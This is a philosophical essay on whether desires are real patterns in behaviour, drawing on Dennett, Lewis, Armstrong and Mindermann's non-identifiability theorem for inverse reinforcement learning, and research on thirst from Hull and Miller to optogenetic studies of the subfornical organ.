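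Mathematicians have proved that the Game of Life grid could hold a machine able to carry out any computation, so it could hold one that plays chess. William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing version would need about 10^13 cells. If each cell were a millimetre across, a screen showing it would be about three kilometres wide. An observer who knew which configurations stood for which moves could predict the next stream of gliders by asking what a player who wanted checkmate would do. Otherwise she would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks.

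Observers of this world know all of its physics and can see everything in it, so a desire for checkmate could not be an undiscovered ingredient. If the machine is trying to win, that is true because of how the cells behave. However, the example is a poor test of whether motives need matching inner parts, because a chess program usually has such parts and a brain may not. The program keeps a record of the board and of the moves it is evaluating, and someone who knew the encoding could find these records among the gliders.

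### A person's wants

Anyone can predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him, without tracing any photons or nerve signals. Dennett thought this saves as much calculation as predicting patterns in the Game of Life without computing every cell.

Suppose the woman with a brother across town has 200 free afternoons, and a neighbour records whether she visits him on each one. The brother is at home on about half of them. Recording each afternoon separately takes 200 bits. The neighbour, who knows the brother's timetable, then predicts her visits with the rule that she wants to see him and goes when she believes he is in. If the rule is right nine times in ten, recording the exceptions takes about 94 bits, so the rule shortens the record if stating it takes fewer than 106 bits.

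This works only if her beliefs mostly follow the facts. If the neighbour has to credit her with a special false belief for each visit she missed, his list of those beliefs will be at least as long as the list of exceptions it replaces. He can also excuse a missed visit by citing a conflicting desire, as Churchland's rule allows, but each excuse lengthens his description, which counts against it under the compression criterion.

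Dennett arranged five philosophers, himself among them, by what they think follows from the success of folk psychology.

Jerry Fodor, at the realist end, held that beliefs and desires are real only if the pattern in behaviour also exists, more cleanly, as structures in the brain. He took these structures to be formulas in an inner "language of thought". On his view, people's behaviour resembles the printed frames because a perfect underlying rule produces the pattern, and slips and distractions add the noise.

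Dennett showed that fairly sharp bars can also emerge from a process that specifies no edges. He scattered black dots thickly around five columns and more thinly between them. Then he repeatedly placed a narrow window, three dots high, at random on the frame and gave all the dots inside it the colour of the majority. He and Churchland suspect that something similar happens when people speak. Words are discrete, so a woman who says "I want to see my brother" may make a vague and shifting condition look definite.

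Observers can tell the two kinds of bar apart because the printed bars almost always have their edges at exactly the tenth, twentieth and thirtieth dots, while the sharpened ones sometimes have an edge at the ninth or the eleventh. Dennett thought it could be rational to ignore this difference and describe both as bars. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict the dots. But someone asking whether a motive is a distinct inner state can't ignore it, because the answer depends on which kind of process produced the pattern.

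Donald Davidson was also a realist, but he did not require matching structures in the brain. He compared different accounts of what a person thinks to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett's realism is milder, because he believed that two accounts of one person could make different predictions and still be equally good.

Richard Rorty thought the pattern existed only in the minds of the people who saw it. Dennett replied that followers of astrology also see an elaborate system of patterns, but nobody has got rich by betting on them. By contrast, people who predict what others will do from what they want do much better than chance.

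Churchland, at the opposite extreme from Fodor, expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people will abandon the old one. Dennett called this a hunch. A description of every neuron would predict more, but it would be close to a bit map and too laborious to use, so a replacement would have to be compact as well as accurate. Even if neuroscientists found one, the old pattern would still pass the compression criterion, because the same data can contain several real patterns.

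An eliminativist could still argue that a compact and successful description can name something that does not exist. Ancient astronomers who supposed that the stars were fixed to a turning sphere could predict much of the night sky from a very short description. The pattern in the stars' positions was real, but there was no sphere. Dennett could answer that "desire" refers only to the pattern, as "centre of gravity" refers only to a point, and that nobody needs to suppose anything like a sphere behind it. Fodor would deny that this is all people mean when they say that someone wants something.

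### Whether every pattern passes

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that if any pattern in data is real, then all of them are. Any set of measurements can be written as the sum of any pattern and a remainder. For example, oceanographers can describe the height of the sea surface as an ellipsoid, which they attribute to the earth's rotation, plus a remainder. They can also describe it as a set of broad hills and valleys, which they attribute to uneven gravity, plus a different remainder. (The sea around Iceland is some 150 metres higher than the sea around Sri Lanka.) Researchers studying one pattern may therefore treat as noise what others use as evidence. McAllister thinks that any limit on how much noise a real pattern may have would be a convention, and that conventions cannot settle what exists.

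But the compression criterion does set a limit that is not a matter of convention. Suppose someone describes frame D as a frame of random dots plus the changes needed to turn those dots into D. This description reproduces D, but the random frame alone takes 900 bits, so the description cannot be shorter than the bit map, and Dennett's criterion excludes it.

McAllister also argues that because the world caused the data as a whole, something must have caused every component of it. This does not follow. A woman with seven pounds in her purse can write that amount as a thousand pounds minus 993, although nobody gave her a thousand pounds and she never spent 993.

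He has a better argument against using compression to find causes. Suppose one pattern has a definite cause and another has none. An experimenter who controls all the other influences on the data could arrange them so that the uncaused pattern gives the shorter description. Similarly, a woman might want to see her brother every week, but his shifts and the bus timetable might happen to allow visits only on dry days. A desire to travel in dry weather would then compress the record of her trips better than a desire to see him. Dennett counts every pattern that improves on the bit map as real, so he does not have to choose between the two desires, but his criterion therefore can't be used to tell which one made her take the bus.

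James Ladyman and Don Ross wanted to count fewer patterns as real. On their definition, as McAllister explains it, a pattern is not real if another real pattern that takes less computation predicts the same things. A wish to see a brother might then not count as real if a simple habit of visiting on Sundays predicted the visits equally well. McAllister objects that this definition allows at most one real pattern in any set of data, and that Ladyman and Ross give no reason to expect only one.

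### What the word "real" adds

Dennett declined to call his view realism or instrumentalism because he thought the view was clearer than either label. Wallace (2024) pursues the question further in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*. A small sealed box of water contains about 10^24 molecules, so fully describing their positions and velocities takes about 6 × 10^24 numbers. Physicists can also describe the water with a few smooth functions for density, pressure and temperature. Wallace holds that the water is a real pattern in the behaviour of the molecules, but he asks what the word "real" adds, since a scientist who calls fluids real will do the same calculations as one who calls them a convenient fiction.

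Fluids, atoms and electrons are all patterns in something more basic, and physicists generally expect the same to be true of space and time. If being such a pattern made a thing a fiction, almost everything would be one. So the fact that a motive is a pattern in something else is no reason to doubt that it is real.

The case for motives being real is nevertheless weaker than the case for water in one respect. Physicists know how to derive the equations for fluids from the equations for atoms, and they have largely done so for dilute gases. Wallace observes that physicists freely accept new higher-level objects, but only as part of a theory they can derive or construct from the lower level. He writes that for cognition there are at most suggestive fragments of such a derivation.

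Tyler Millhouse proposed a stricter criterion than Dennett's in *Really Real Patterns* (2021). According to the Santa Fe Institute, he argues that the more complex the interpretation needed to find a pattern in a system, the less real the pattern is likely to be. In a well-known cautionary example, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed that a careless analysis of the measurements would find activity in its brain.

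Millhouse measures an interpretation by the length of the program needed to translate the system's physical states into the pattern. In the Game of Life, one program can translate streams of gliders into chess moves for a whole game. Someone who claimed to see a chess game in television static would need a new program for every move. For a person, the program would translate states of the brain and body into wants. The woman's wish to see her brother would be a real feature of her if one short program worked week after week, but not if researchers had to rewrite it for every visit.

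This standard requires more than a shorter description of behaviour, but it does not require Fodor's formulas in the head. It might also distinguish a person from Block's machine, which converses by looking up its replies in a list. A rule for attributing motives to that machine would probably have to be very long, because the entries in its list need not have anything in common except what they mean to a reader.

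### How brains might find patterns

Dennett mostly took it for granted that people see one another as wanting things. Gładziejewski offers an account of how people might come to see the world as they do. He relies on predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts the signals from the senses and revises its model of the world to reduce the errors. He measures how well a model M compresses data D by its total description length:

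TDL(M) = L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the length of the model and L(D | M) is the length of whatever the model fails to predict. These correspond to the rule for the bars and the list of exceptions. In an ideal code, something with probability P takes −log₂ P bits, so the total becomes

−log₂ P(M) − log₂ P(D | M)

By Bayes' rule, the model with the smallest total is also the most probable given the data. So a brain that found the most probable explanation of its sensations would also have found the best compression of them. Gładziejewski acknowledges that whether brains use codes anywhere near the ideal is an open question.

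He applies this mainly to selves and physical objects. It is efficient to treat a cat as one thing, because the movement of its paws predicts where its tail will go. Nobody gains anything by treating the cat's whiskers, a pizza crust and the dust on a cupboard as one thing. Treating motives as real could be justified in the same way. A neighbour who thinks the woman wants to see her brother can predict that she will take the stairs, wear her coat and turn a particular way in the street.

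The resulting realism is limited because the data are now the observer's own sensations rather than the other person's behaviour. Gładziejewski accepts that a brain in a vat with the same sensations would find the same patterns, and that they would be just as real. By this standard, the neighbour's twin in a vat would be right to attribute a wish to a woman who did not exist. The account could explain why people naturally see motives in one another, but it does not establish that anyone has them.

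Gładziejewski also suggests that some patterns depend more on the observer than others. Saying where a baby is mostly describes the baby, while calling it cute is more a projection of the observer's feelings. Motives could fall anywhere between these two cases.

### Prediction and causation

Several people who read a draft of *Real Patterns* thought it implied that beliefs have no effects. Dennett replied that anyone who finds such a predictive pattern has thereby discovered a causal power. His example was a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which will draw a larger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Changing the colour of the letters will affect the crowd less than changing what passers-by take them to mean.

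This is too strong as a general claim about prediction, since a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. The restaurant sign is more persuasive because someone can change it and see what happens. But changing the sign changes what people believe about lunch, not their desire for it. To test the desire, an experimenter could leave the sign as it is and feed half the passers-by before they reach it. If fewer of the fed people went in than the unfed, that would be some evidence that wanting lunch had brought in the others, although a meal changes more about a person than her desire for lunch.

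## One record of behaviour, several sets of motives

A woman on a diet leaves the cake alone every afternoon and eats a slice every night. Her neighbour can predict when she will eat cake, but what he has seen fits several accounts of what she wants. She may want cake at night and be getting what she wants. Or perhaps she wants to be thin but loses her resolve when she is tired. Her behaviour even fits the odd suggestion that she wants to leave the cake alone at night and perversely does the opposite every time.

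| Account | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Cake-lover | Cake at night and none in the afternoon | She does whatever best serves her wants |
| Weak-willed | To be thin | She serves her wants well until she is tired, then eats what is in front of her |
| Perverse | Cake in the afternoon and none at night | She does whatever serves her wants worst |
| Indifferent | Nothing, or anything at all | She does the same things whatever she wants |

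One afternoon, the neighbour could offer to keep the cake in his kitchen until morning. A woman who only wanted cake at night would refuse, while one who wanted to be thin and knew her own weakness might accept. But if she accepts, someone who favours the cake-lover account can make it fit again by adding that she also wants her neighbour to look after her cake, though this makes the account less plausible.

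### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that such repairs are always possible. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers try to infer what a person wants from what she does. They describe her wants by a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and it includes all her good sense, biases and lapses. Her policy π lists what she does in every situation. A planner and a reward function together fit her if

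p(R) = π

They assume that the observer already knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so watching her longer cannot help him.

Any reward function can fit any policy π. To prove this, take a planner p that produces π whatever reward function R it receives, so that p(R) = π for every R. This is the indifferent account, and it is consistent with the woman wanting cake, wanting to be thin or wanting to ruin her health.

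For the cake-lover account, let R_π give 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and let the planner g choose the action with the highest immediate reward. In the afternoon, leaving the cake scores 1 and eating it scores 0, so she leaves it. At night the scores are reversed, so she eats it. On this account she is fully rational. The same construction gives g(R_π) = π for any policy π.

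For the perverse account, let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If p and R fit her, then

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

and so −p and −R fit her too. Applied to g and R_π, this gives the perverse account in the table. But it also applies to sensible accounts. If the weak-willed account fits, so does one on which the woman wants to be fat, thwarts herself all day and succeeds only at night.

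Some of the ambiguity in rewards is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, doesn't change the order in which a person prefers outcomes, but multiplying every reward by minus one reverses it.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* discusses scientific theories that make exactly the same predictions. People who only want predictions can use any of them, but a friend who wants to help the dieter has to decide whether to hide the cake or bring her another. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to this problem. Whatever the friend does, some reward function makes his choice at least half as bad as the worst mistake possible under any reward function. He cannot rule that reward function out, because every reward function fits her behaviour.

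### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists who have too many hypotheses usually prefer the simplest, and Dennett likewise required a real pattern to shorten the description of the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them both. Suppose someone has written such a program for the weak-willed account. One more line, which applies the planner to the reward, turns it into a program for the woman's policy. A few further lines turn that into a program for the cake-lover account, by giving 1 to whatever the policy does and choosing the highest reward. So

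length of the cake-lover program ≤ length of the weak-willed program + a few lines

Similar steps turn any sensible account into an indifferent or perverse one, so a preference for short programs can never count heavily against these alternatives. Reversing a sensible account takes only two minus signs, so simplicity gives little reason to say that a woman wants to be thin rather than fat.

The result depends somewhat on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is written as the single character "0" and all the others are extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but how to define a reasonable language is an open problem.

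They also suspect that sensible accounts are much longer than the silly ones, in which case simplicity would favour the wrong answer. A sensible account has to specify which of the woman's actions are mistakes and how bad each one is, and her policy does not contain that information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Anyone who calls this a bias has to state its size for each product. This argument is plausible, but they offer its conclusion as a conjecture. If the conjecture is false, the shortest program for the woman's behaviour might calculate what a weak-willed person who wanted to be thin would do, and the cake-lover program would contain a hidden version of that calculation.

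The theorem assumes that the observer knows everything the woman would do, but in practice he has seen only a few dozen nights. He cannot write down R_π until he knows how she acts, so the cake-lover account predicts nothing new, just like the lectern's supposed wish to stay where it is. The claim that she wants to be thin does predict something new, such as what she will order in a restaurant. That is a reason to prefer it to the cake-lover account, but not to the reversed version of the weak-willed account, which makes the same predictions.

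A better objection to the reversed account is that it misuses the word "want". People tend to pursue what they want, and the woman who supposedly wants to be fat spends her days doing the opposite. That seems right, but it is a premise about what counts as wanting, and nobody could have learned it from her behaviour. If people never acted against their wants, the weak-willed account would be impossible too. So the premise has to allow lapses at night but rule out a lifetime of acting against one's wants, and we can't tell from her behaviour where to draw that line.

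### Assuming that people choose well

Most researchers who infer rewards from behaviour avoid the problem by assuming that people choose well, or at least choose better options more often than worse ones. Even then, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), an agent's behaviour determines her rewards only up to a quantity that depends on the situation she is in. Suppose the dieter gains five units of pleasure whenever she enters the kitchen and loses five whenever she leaves it. Since she always leaves eventually, the two cancel (ignoring any discount for delay). She therefore chooses exactly as she would without either, and no record of her choices could reveal whether entering the kitchen gives her pleasure.

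*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that several reward functions can fit a person's choices because those choices depend only on differences between the options available at the time. Researchers can adopt a convention to select one of these functions, but the selection is then based on the convention rather than on the person's choices.

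Beliefs raise a similar difficulty. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour only partly identifies an agent's model of the world. The dieter might eat the cake because she thinks it contains no sugar.

Other recent work does not require the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) seeks only a reward that would produce approximately the same strategic behaviour, but still assumes that some of the players choose approximately optimally. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that real behaviour is noisy and sometimes poor. It also cites a 2022 proof that researchers who observe varied enough environments can apply what they have learned to a new one without fully identifying the reward. This helps with prediction, but the cake-lover and weak-willed accounts disagree about whether the dieter chooses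 well at night, so assuming that she does means assuming that one of them is right.

### Charity

Lewis (1974) raised a similar problem in philosophy. *Radical Interpretation* imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the mass and charge of each particle in him, his whole history and how each of his states depends on the others. We then have to work out what he believes, desires and means. Lewis was asking how the physical facts determine these other facts, not how an investigator could discover them in practice.

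Lewis answered that common sense supplies constraints. Under his Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for the way he moves. Ideally, each movement should be the one with the highest expected utility given those beliefs and desires. Under the Principle of Charity, Karl should believe and desire what the interpreter thinks he ought to. Donald Davidson had already proposed that interpreters look for a theory on which a speaker is consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". Lewis added an allowance for Karl's circumstances. Karl should have roughly the beliefs we would have formed from his evidence, and roughly the desires our basic values would have produced in his circumstances. The match is only rough because upbringing can change values, and Karl may have learned to like raw eel. But charity does exclude some desires, and *Lewis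 on Indeterminacy and Meaning Constraints* cites Lewis's example of a basic desire for a saucer of mud.

Charity rules out the perverse and indifferent accounts of the dieter. It is less help with the other two, since many people want cake and many want to be thin. Rationalization favours the account in which she loves cake, because it always gives her a good reason for what she does. But if nearly everyone else who goes on a diet wants to be thin, charity gives us a reason to think that she does too. Lewis expected such conflicts. He accepted that sometimes no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly and that different compromises may be equally good. He gave "the confused desires of a compulsive thief" as a possible example, and the dieter's case seems much like it.

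Lewis would not accept that two quite different interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that philosophers had not yet found all the principles. He called this a credo, and his only support for it was that nobody had produced a convincing counterexample. The reversed accounts are not counterexamples, because they violate the principle of charity, but they do show how much his view relies on charity to rule out rival interpretations. Lewis could reply that this is not a problem, since in his view the principles partly define what "desire" means.

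In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) revised the method so that one interprets Karl by whatever scheme works best for his kind. He compared Karl to a defective pocket calculator. A hardware state counts as storing a particular number because it does so in other calculators of the same model, even if it does something else in this one. Likewise, the dieter might be in a state that makes most people refuse cake, and that state could be a wish to be thin even though she eats the cake. Researchers could then check the weak-willed account, provided that people are similar enough inside.

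In *Radical interpretation and decision theory* (2021), Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that the Rationalization Principle cannot do what Lewis needed. In the version of decision theory that he and Davidson relied on, a person's preferences fix only the product of how likely she thinks something is and how much she values it. That product is 1.2 whether the dieter thinks her diet has a 40 per cent chance of success and values success at 3, or thinks the chance is 60 per cent and values success at 2. Stronger versions of the theory can separate the two numbers, but they require her to have preferences about impossible acts, such as one with the same outcome whether or not a meteorite has killed everybody. This is a serious problem for anyone who starts from choices alone, but less serious for Lewis in 1983, who assigned attitudes to whole physical states and could use what happens in her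 brain as well as what she picks.

### Brown, Jones and Ella

*Real Patterns* illustrates Dennett's view that rival interpretations can be equally good. In his example, two people, Brown and Jones, predict what a woman called Ella will do from what they think she believes and wants. Their interpretations agree in general but differ in some details, and they sometimes lead to different predictions, unlike an account and its reversal.

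Suppose the two interpreters predict 100 of her choices between two options. They agree on 90 and are right about 80 of those. They disagree on the other 10, and each is right about 5, so each predicts 85 choices correctly overall. If there is no pattern in which of them is right when they disagree, neither can improve his interpretation by studying the disagreements he got wrong.

In one of Dennett's examples, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones does not. Dennett denied that her doing so would show that Brown understood her and Jones did not. Jones can treat his mistake as noise, just as Brown does when he wrongly predicts her dinner order. An interpreter cannot excuse every mistake this way, and if he has to claim that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, his interpretation has failed. But Dennett thought two interpretations could disagree in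 crucial cases without ever needing such excuses, with no deeper fact to settle which was right.

Dennett conceded that in Ella's last moments the evidence would favour Brown, and that enough detail might have done so earlier. But he thought that using such detail meant abandoning the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. That is a fair answer to someone choosing a method of prediction, but someone who wants to know whether Ella wished to die has no reason to ignore evidence just because it comes from her brain. If a particular state reliably preceded such decisions, a realist could reasonably identify it with the wish. Dennett himself wrote that lasting ties are possible if Fodor is wrong that structures in the brain explain why the pattern is visible.

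### Evidence from inside

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the agent. In an appendix, they describe Alice playing poker against Bob and holding a full house, kings over tens. Only four tens would beat her, an unlikely hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice might stay in because she wants the money and is judging her chances from the cards. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he has the tens. These motives are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to stay in.

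If Alice were a program, we could read her code. One version calculates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if that chance is above a half. Another estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is below a half. We could tell from the code what Alice wants only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that. Nobody has labelled the parts of a brain, so a neuroscientist would have to establish what each one represents. She could begin by finding out what makes a signal rise, how it affects later behaviour and whether blocking it changes anything.

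Such evidence would count against the perverse account of the dieter. That account requires her brain to rank the options and then pick the lowest, and a researcher could look for that extra step. A defender could reply that the researcher has read the ranking upside down, but if the top options were also the ones she enjoyed, learned to repeat and asked for by name, he would have to reverse the meaning of all that evidence too.

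Her history is relevant for the same reason. If she began leaving the cake alone in the afternoon the week after a doctor warned her about her weight, a wish to be thin explains the change better than a dislike of afternoon cake. What she says about herself is also evidence, although people sometimes misreport their motives. None of this evidence gets around the theorem by itself, because speech is behaviour too, and a planner can be perverse about it. The evidence helps only if we already assume that people mostly mean what they say.

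People do seem to share such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that observers often agree about what somebody wants and where she is being irrational. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, they infer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from watching behaviour. This agreement does not prove the assumptions true, though people are similar enough that it is reasonable to start by treating a stranger as roughly like oneself. People also don't always agree. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

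### No evidence and no fact

The theorem concerns what an observer can infer from behaviour, so it leaves open whether there is a fact about what the dieter wants. Two women could behave identically in every situation while only one of them had a state that tracked her weight and lost its influence when she was tired. A realist could say that they wanted different things, even though their behaviour would not distinguish them. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, who assume realism, also distinguish what an interpreter can infer from what the dieter wants. If she has a definite desire that the interpreter's method cannot identify, the method has failed, but her desire is still definite.

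The case is different if two accounts of the dieter's motives remain equally good given every physical fact about her and every principle that belongs to the idea of wanting. Lewis assumed that two physically identical people could not differ in what they wanted. On that assumption, no further fact could decide between the accounts, and her desires are indeterminate where the accounts conflict. Behaviour alone could never establish this, since one would also have to look inside her and find nothing that favoured either account.

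Lewis thought people could still talk about what someone wants in such a case. They could attribute only the desires on which the best interpretations agree, but then they could not say whether the dieter wants to be thin. More boldly, they could attribute every desire that any of those interpretations includes. The dieter would then want the cake and also want to be thin, which is what most people would have said about her anyway.

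## Thirst: a variable in a theory that became a brain circuit

The neighbour could not tell from the dieter's behaviour what she wanted. In the 1940s, thirst was little more than a term in an equation, but researchers who study it can now look inside the brain as well as observe behaviour, and they can change what they find there.

Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, proposed in *Principles of Behavior* (1943) that two quantities multiply to give the strength of an animal's tendency to act:

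tendency to respond = habit strength × drive

In Hull's theory, habit strength comes from training and drive from need. A rat that has learned to press a bar for water keeps the habit all day, but it presses hard only after some hours without water. Drive was general, so going without either food or water raised it, and it energized whatever habits the situation aroused. To explain why a thirsty rat goes to the water and not the food, Hull added stimuli specific to each need, such as a dry throat. His theory therefore explained the energizing and the directing of behaviour separately, while the ordinary word "thirst" covers both.

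### Nine links or six

Neal Miller, who studied drives at Yale, drew thirst as a diagram. On one side he put three things that make a rat thirsty: hours without water, dry food and an injection of salt solution. On the other he put three effects of thirst: drinking more, pressing a bar faster for water, and tolerating more bitter quinine before refusing to drink. Linking every cause directly to every effect takes nine arrows. If all the causes act on thirst and thirst produces all the effects, six are enough. In general, m causes and n effects need m × n direct links, or m + n links through a single variable. With two of each, both diagrams need four links, but with ten of each, the single variable reduces the number from 100 to 20.

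The National Academy of Sciences' *Neal Miller* (2024) quotes him as taking aesthetic pleasure in theories and experiments that fit together parsimoniously. But the diagram with six arrows also makes a stronger claim than the diagram with nine. Suppose thirst is a single quantity T, and each measure rises with it:

water drunk = f(T), bar presses = g(T), quinine tolerated = h(T)

If twelve hours without water and a certain dose of salt make rats drink the same amount, T must be the same in both groups, so they must also press the bar equally often and tolerate the same amount of quinine. With nine separate links, the groups could differ on those two measures. The psychologists MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) noticed the same consequence in Hull's system. Apart from measurement error, measures that depend on one inner quantity must correlate perfectly, though not necessarily in a straight line.

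Miller found that his measures of thirst did not rise and fall together. How seriously this threatens the idea of a single variable depends on the kind of mismatch. As a rat gets thirstier, its drinking may level off because its stomach is full, while its bar pressing keeps increasing. A single variable can still explain this, because drinking has reached its ceiling. The theory has a bigger problem if one treatment produces more drinking but less bar pressing than another, because a single variable T cannot be both higher and lower.

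Other experimenters later matched two groups of animals on how much they drank. They made one group thirsty with a drug and the other by withholding water, and chose treatments that led both to drink the same amount in separate tests. Ten minutes after the drug, the drugged animals refused quinine solutions weaker than those the deprived animals accepted. After 25 minutes the difference was no longer significant. The experimenters concluded that the drug's effect was still building up at ten minutes. If so, the two measures disagreed partly because they were taken at different times, while the animals' state was changing. A single thirst variable can then be reconciled with this experiment, but if timing can always be used to explain disagreements, no result could count against that variable. The timing explanation therefore needs its own test, such as measuring both responses at the same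 moment.

### A summary or a thing inside

Whether Miller's T exists depends on what someone means by it. MacCorquodale and Meehl distinguished two kinds of concept that psychologists had been confusing. An intervening variable is a quantity placed between causes and behaviour to summarize their relationship, and it implies nothing about what happens inside the animal. A hypothetical construct is an unobserved entity or process that a theorist claims exists.

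They compared a wire's resistance with an electron. A wire's resistance is defined by how much current a given voltage drives through it, so anyone who accepts the measurements must accept that the wire has that resistance. The theory of electrons goes beyond the measurements that support it, so it could be false even if they are all correct.

Hull's habit strength is their main example. He calculated it from the amount of reward w, the delay before reward t, the interval between signal and response t′, and the number of rewards N:

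habit strength = M(1 − e^(−kw)) × e^(−jt) × e^(−ut′) × (1 − e^(−iN))

The other letters are constants. Anyone could name the last factor "cumulative reinforcement", or multiply three factors together and name the product. MacCorquodale and Meehl counted 15 equivalent ways of grouping the four factors. If the equation fits the data, all these groupings "exist" in the trivial sense that the law holds, and a psychologist can choose between them only by convenience.

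By this standard, thirst as an intervening variable is just the part of the equation that contains hours without water and the other causes. No discovery about the brain could refute it, but it could still fail if its different measures disagreed. Physicists can measure an electric current by the silver it deposits or by how far it moves a needle, and it is a fact about the world that the two methods agree. Miller's results cast doubt on whether the measures of thirst also agree.

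MacCorquodale and Meehl accepted hypothetical constructs but wanted psychologists to admit when they were using one. They complained that psychoanalysts introduced libido as a general name for sexual needs, then explained symptoms by saying that it flowed, got dammed up and returned to earlier channels. They argued that a hypothetical construct has to be compatible with what anatomists and physiologists know, and the nervous system has no pipes for libido to flow through. An instrumentalist can treat thirst as just an intervening variable, but a realist has to make a further claim that could be wrong about the brain.

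### Skinner's objection

B. F. Skinner thought that psychologists should explain behavior without inner drives, even if drives exist. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), he described a chain from water deprivation through thirst to drinking. If deprivation reliably produces thirst and thirst reliably produces drinking, then deprivation reliably produces drinking, and a psychologist can state that law without mentioning thirst. Skinner added that nobody at the time could directly alter the nervous system of a behaving animal at the right moment. To make an animal drink, a psychologist still had to withhold water, so knowing about thirst gave her no further control.

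He also thought such explanations were often empty. Schultheiss and Wirth (2018) give a similar example, in which someone explains aggressive behaviour by an aggression drive and infers the drive from that behaviour. The explanation is circular until there is an independent way to measure the drive.

Miller's diagram partly avoids the charge of circularity. An experimenter can infer thirst from how much a rat drinks, then use it to predict something she has not yet measured, such as how much quinine the rat will tolerate. But Skinner could accept the prediction and still treat "thirst" as shorthand for a set of laws about deprivation and behaviour. Answering him would require showing that thirst, the middle of the chain, does something that causes outside the animal do not already account for.

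### Sober's test

In *Black box inference* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed a way to test for an inner variable, and applied it to a conditioning experiment and to the question of whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. He argues in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* that parsimony is sometimes evidence about what the world is like rather than a matter of taste. A model with a common inner variable and a model without one predict different correlations among the effects.

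To take an invented example, suppose experimenters keep 100 similar rats without water for the same number of hours. Half become thirsty and half, for whatever reason, do not. A thirsty rat has a probability of 0.8 of pressing a bar for water and, separately, a probability of 0.8 of drinking a bitter solution. For the other rats each probability is 0.2. Overall, half the rats press and half drink. If deprivation acted on pressing and drinking by separate routes, the two would be independent once deprivation is fixed, and about 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent of the rats would do both. With thirst as a common cause, the share is

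0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34

or 34 per cent. Knowing that a rat pressed the bar tells the experimenters something about whether it will drink, although every rat had the same treatment. In the model without thirst, the treatment "screens off" one response from the other, meaning that once the treatment is known, either response gives no further information about the other.

In MacCorquodale and Meehl's strict sense, an intervening variable is a quantity calculated from the causes. It therefore has the same value in all 100 rats and cannot produce this extra correlation. If some rats are thirstier than others after identical treatment, thirst cannot be just another name for the treatment, and Skinner's shortcut loses information.

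Still, the correlation does not establish that the common cause is thirst. Some rats may be livelier than others and do more of everything. The experimenters could test this by offering food, since livelier rats should press more for that too. Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, makes a related objection to Sober's use of the test on chimpanzees. When chimpanzees steal food from a competitor, they prefer an opaque tunnel to a transparent one and a quiet trapdoor to a noisy one. Sober reasoned that if they think about what the competitor notices, success with the tunnel should raise the probability of success with the trapdoor. Andrews replied that a chimpanzee might connect the two without any idea of minds. It could learn to avoid being detected, in the sense in which litmus paper detects acid. The correlation could therefore show that the two choices share an inner cause without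 showing that the cause is a thought about what the competitor notices.

### The subfornical organ

By the 1950s the Swedish physiologist Bengt Andersson had made goats drink by injecting small amounts of salt solution into the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. But early methods of stimulation reached many kinds of cell at once. Elliot Valenstein and colleagues later found that if a current through the hypothalamus made rats eat, the same current would often make them drink or gnaw once the experimenters took the food away, so it was hard to say what motive, if any, the current had produced.

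In *Thirst driving and suppressing signals encoded by distinct neural populations in the brain*, Oka, Ye and Zuker (2015) stimulated neurons more selectively. They targeted the subfornical organ, a small brain structure that can respond to how salty the blood is because it lacks the usual barrier between brain and blood. They gave particular neurons there a light-sensitive protein so that they could switch them on through an optical fibre. When they activated one group of excitatory neurons, mice that had already drunk their fill began drinking at once and stopped when the light went off. The effect was specific to water. When they activated a different group, thirsty mice drank much less.

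This is the control that Skinner said psychologists lacked. The experimenters left the mouse's blood, stomach and training as they were and changed the middle link of the chain, and the mouse drank without having been deprived of water. This is also the kind of intervention that the interventionist account of causation requires, and it is fairly clear what the experimenters held fixed.

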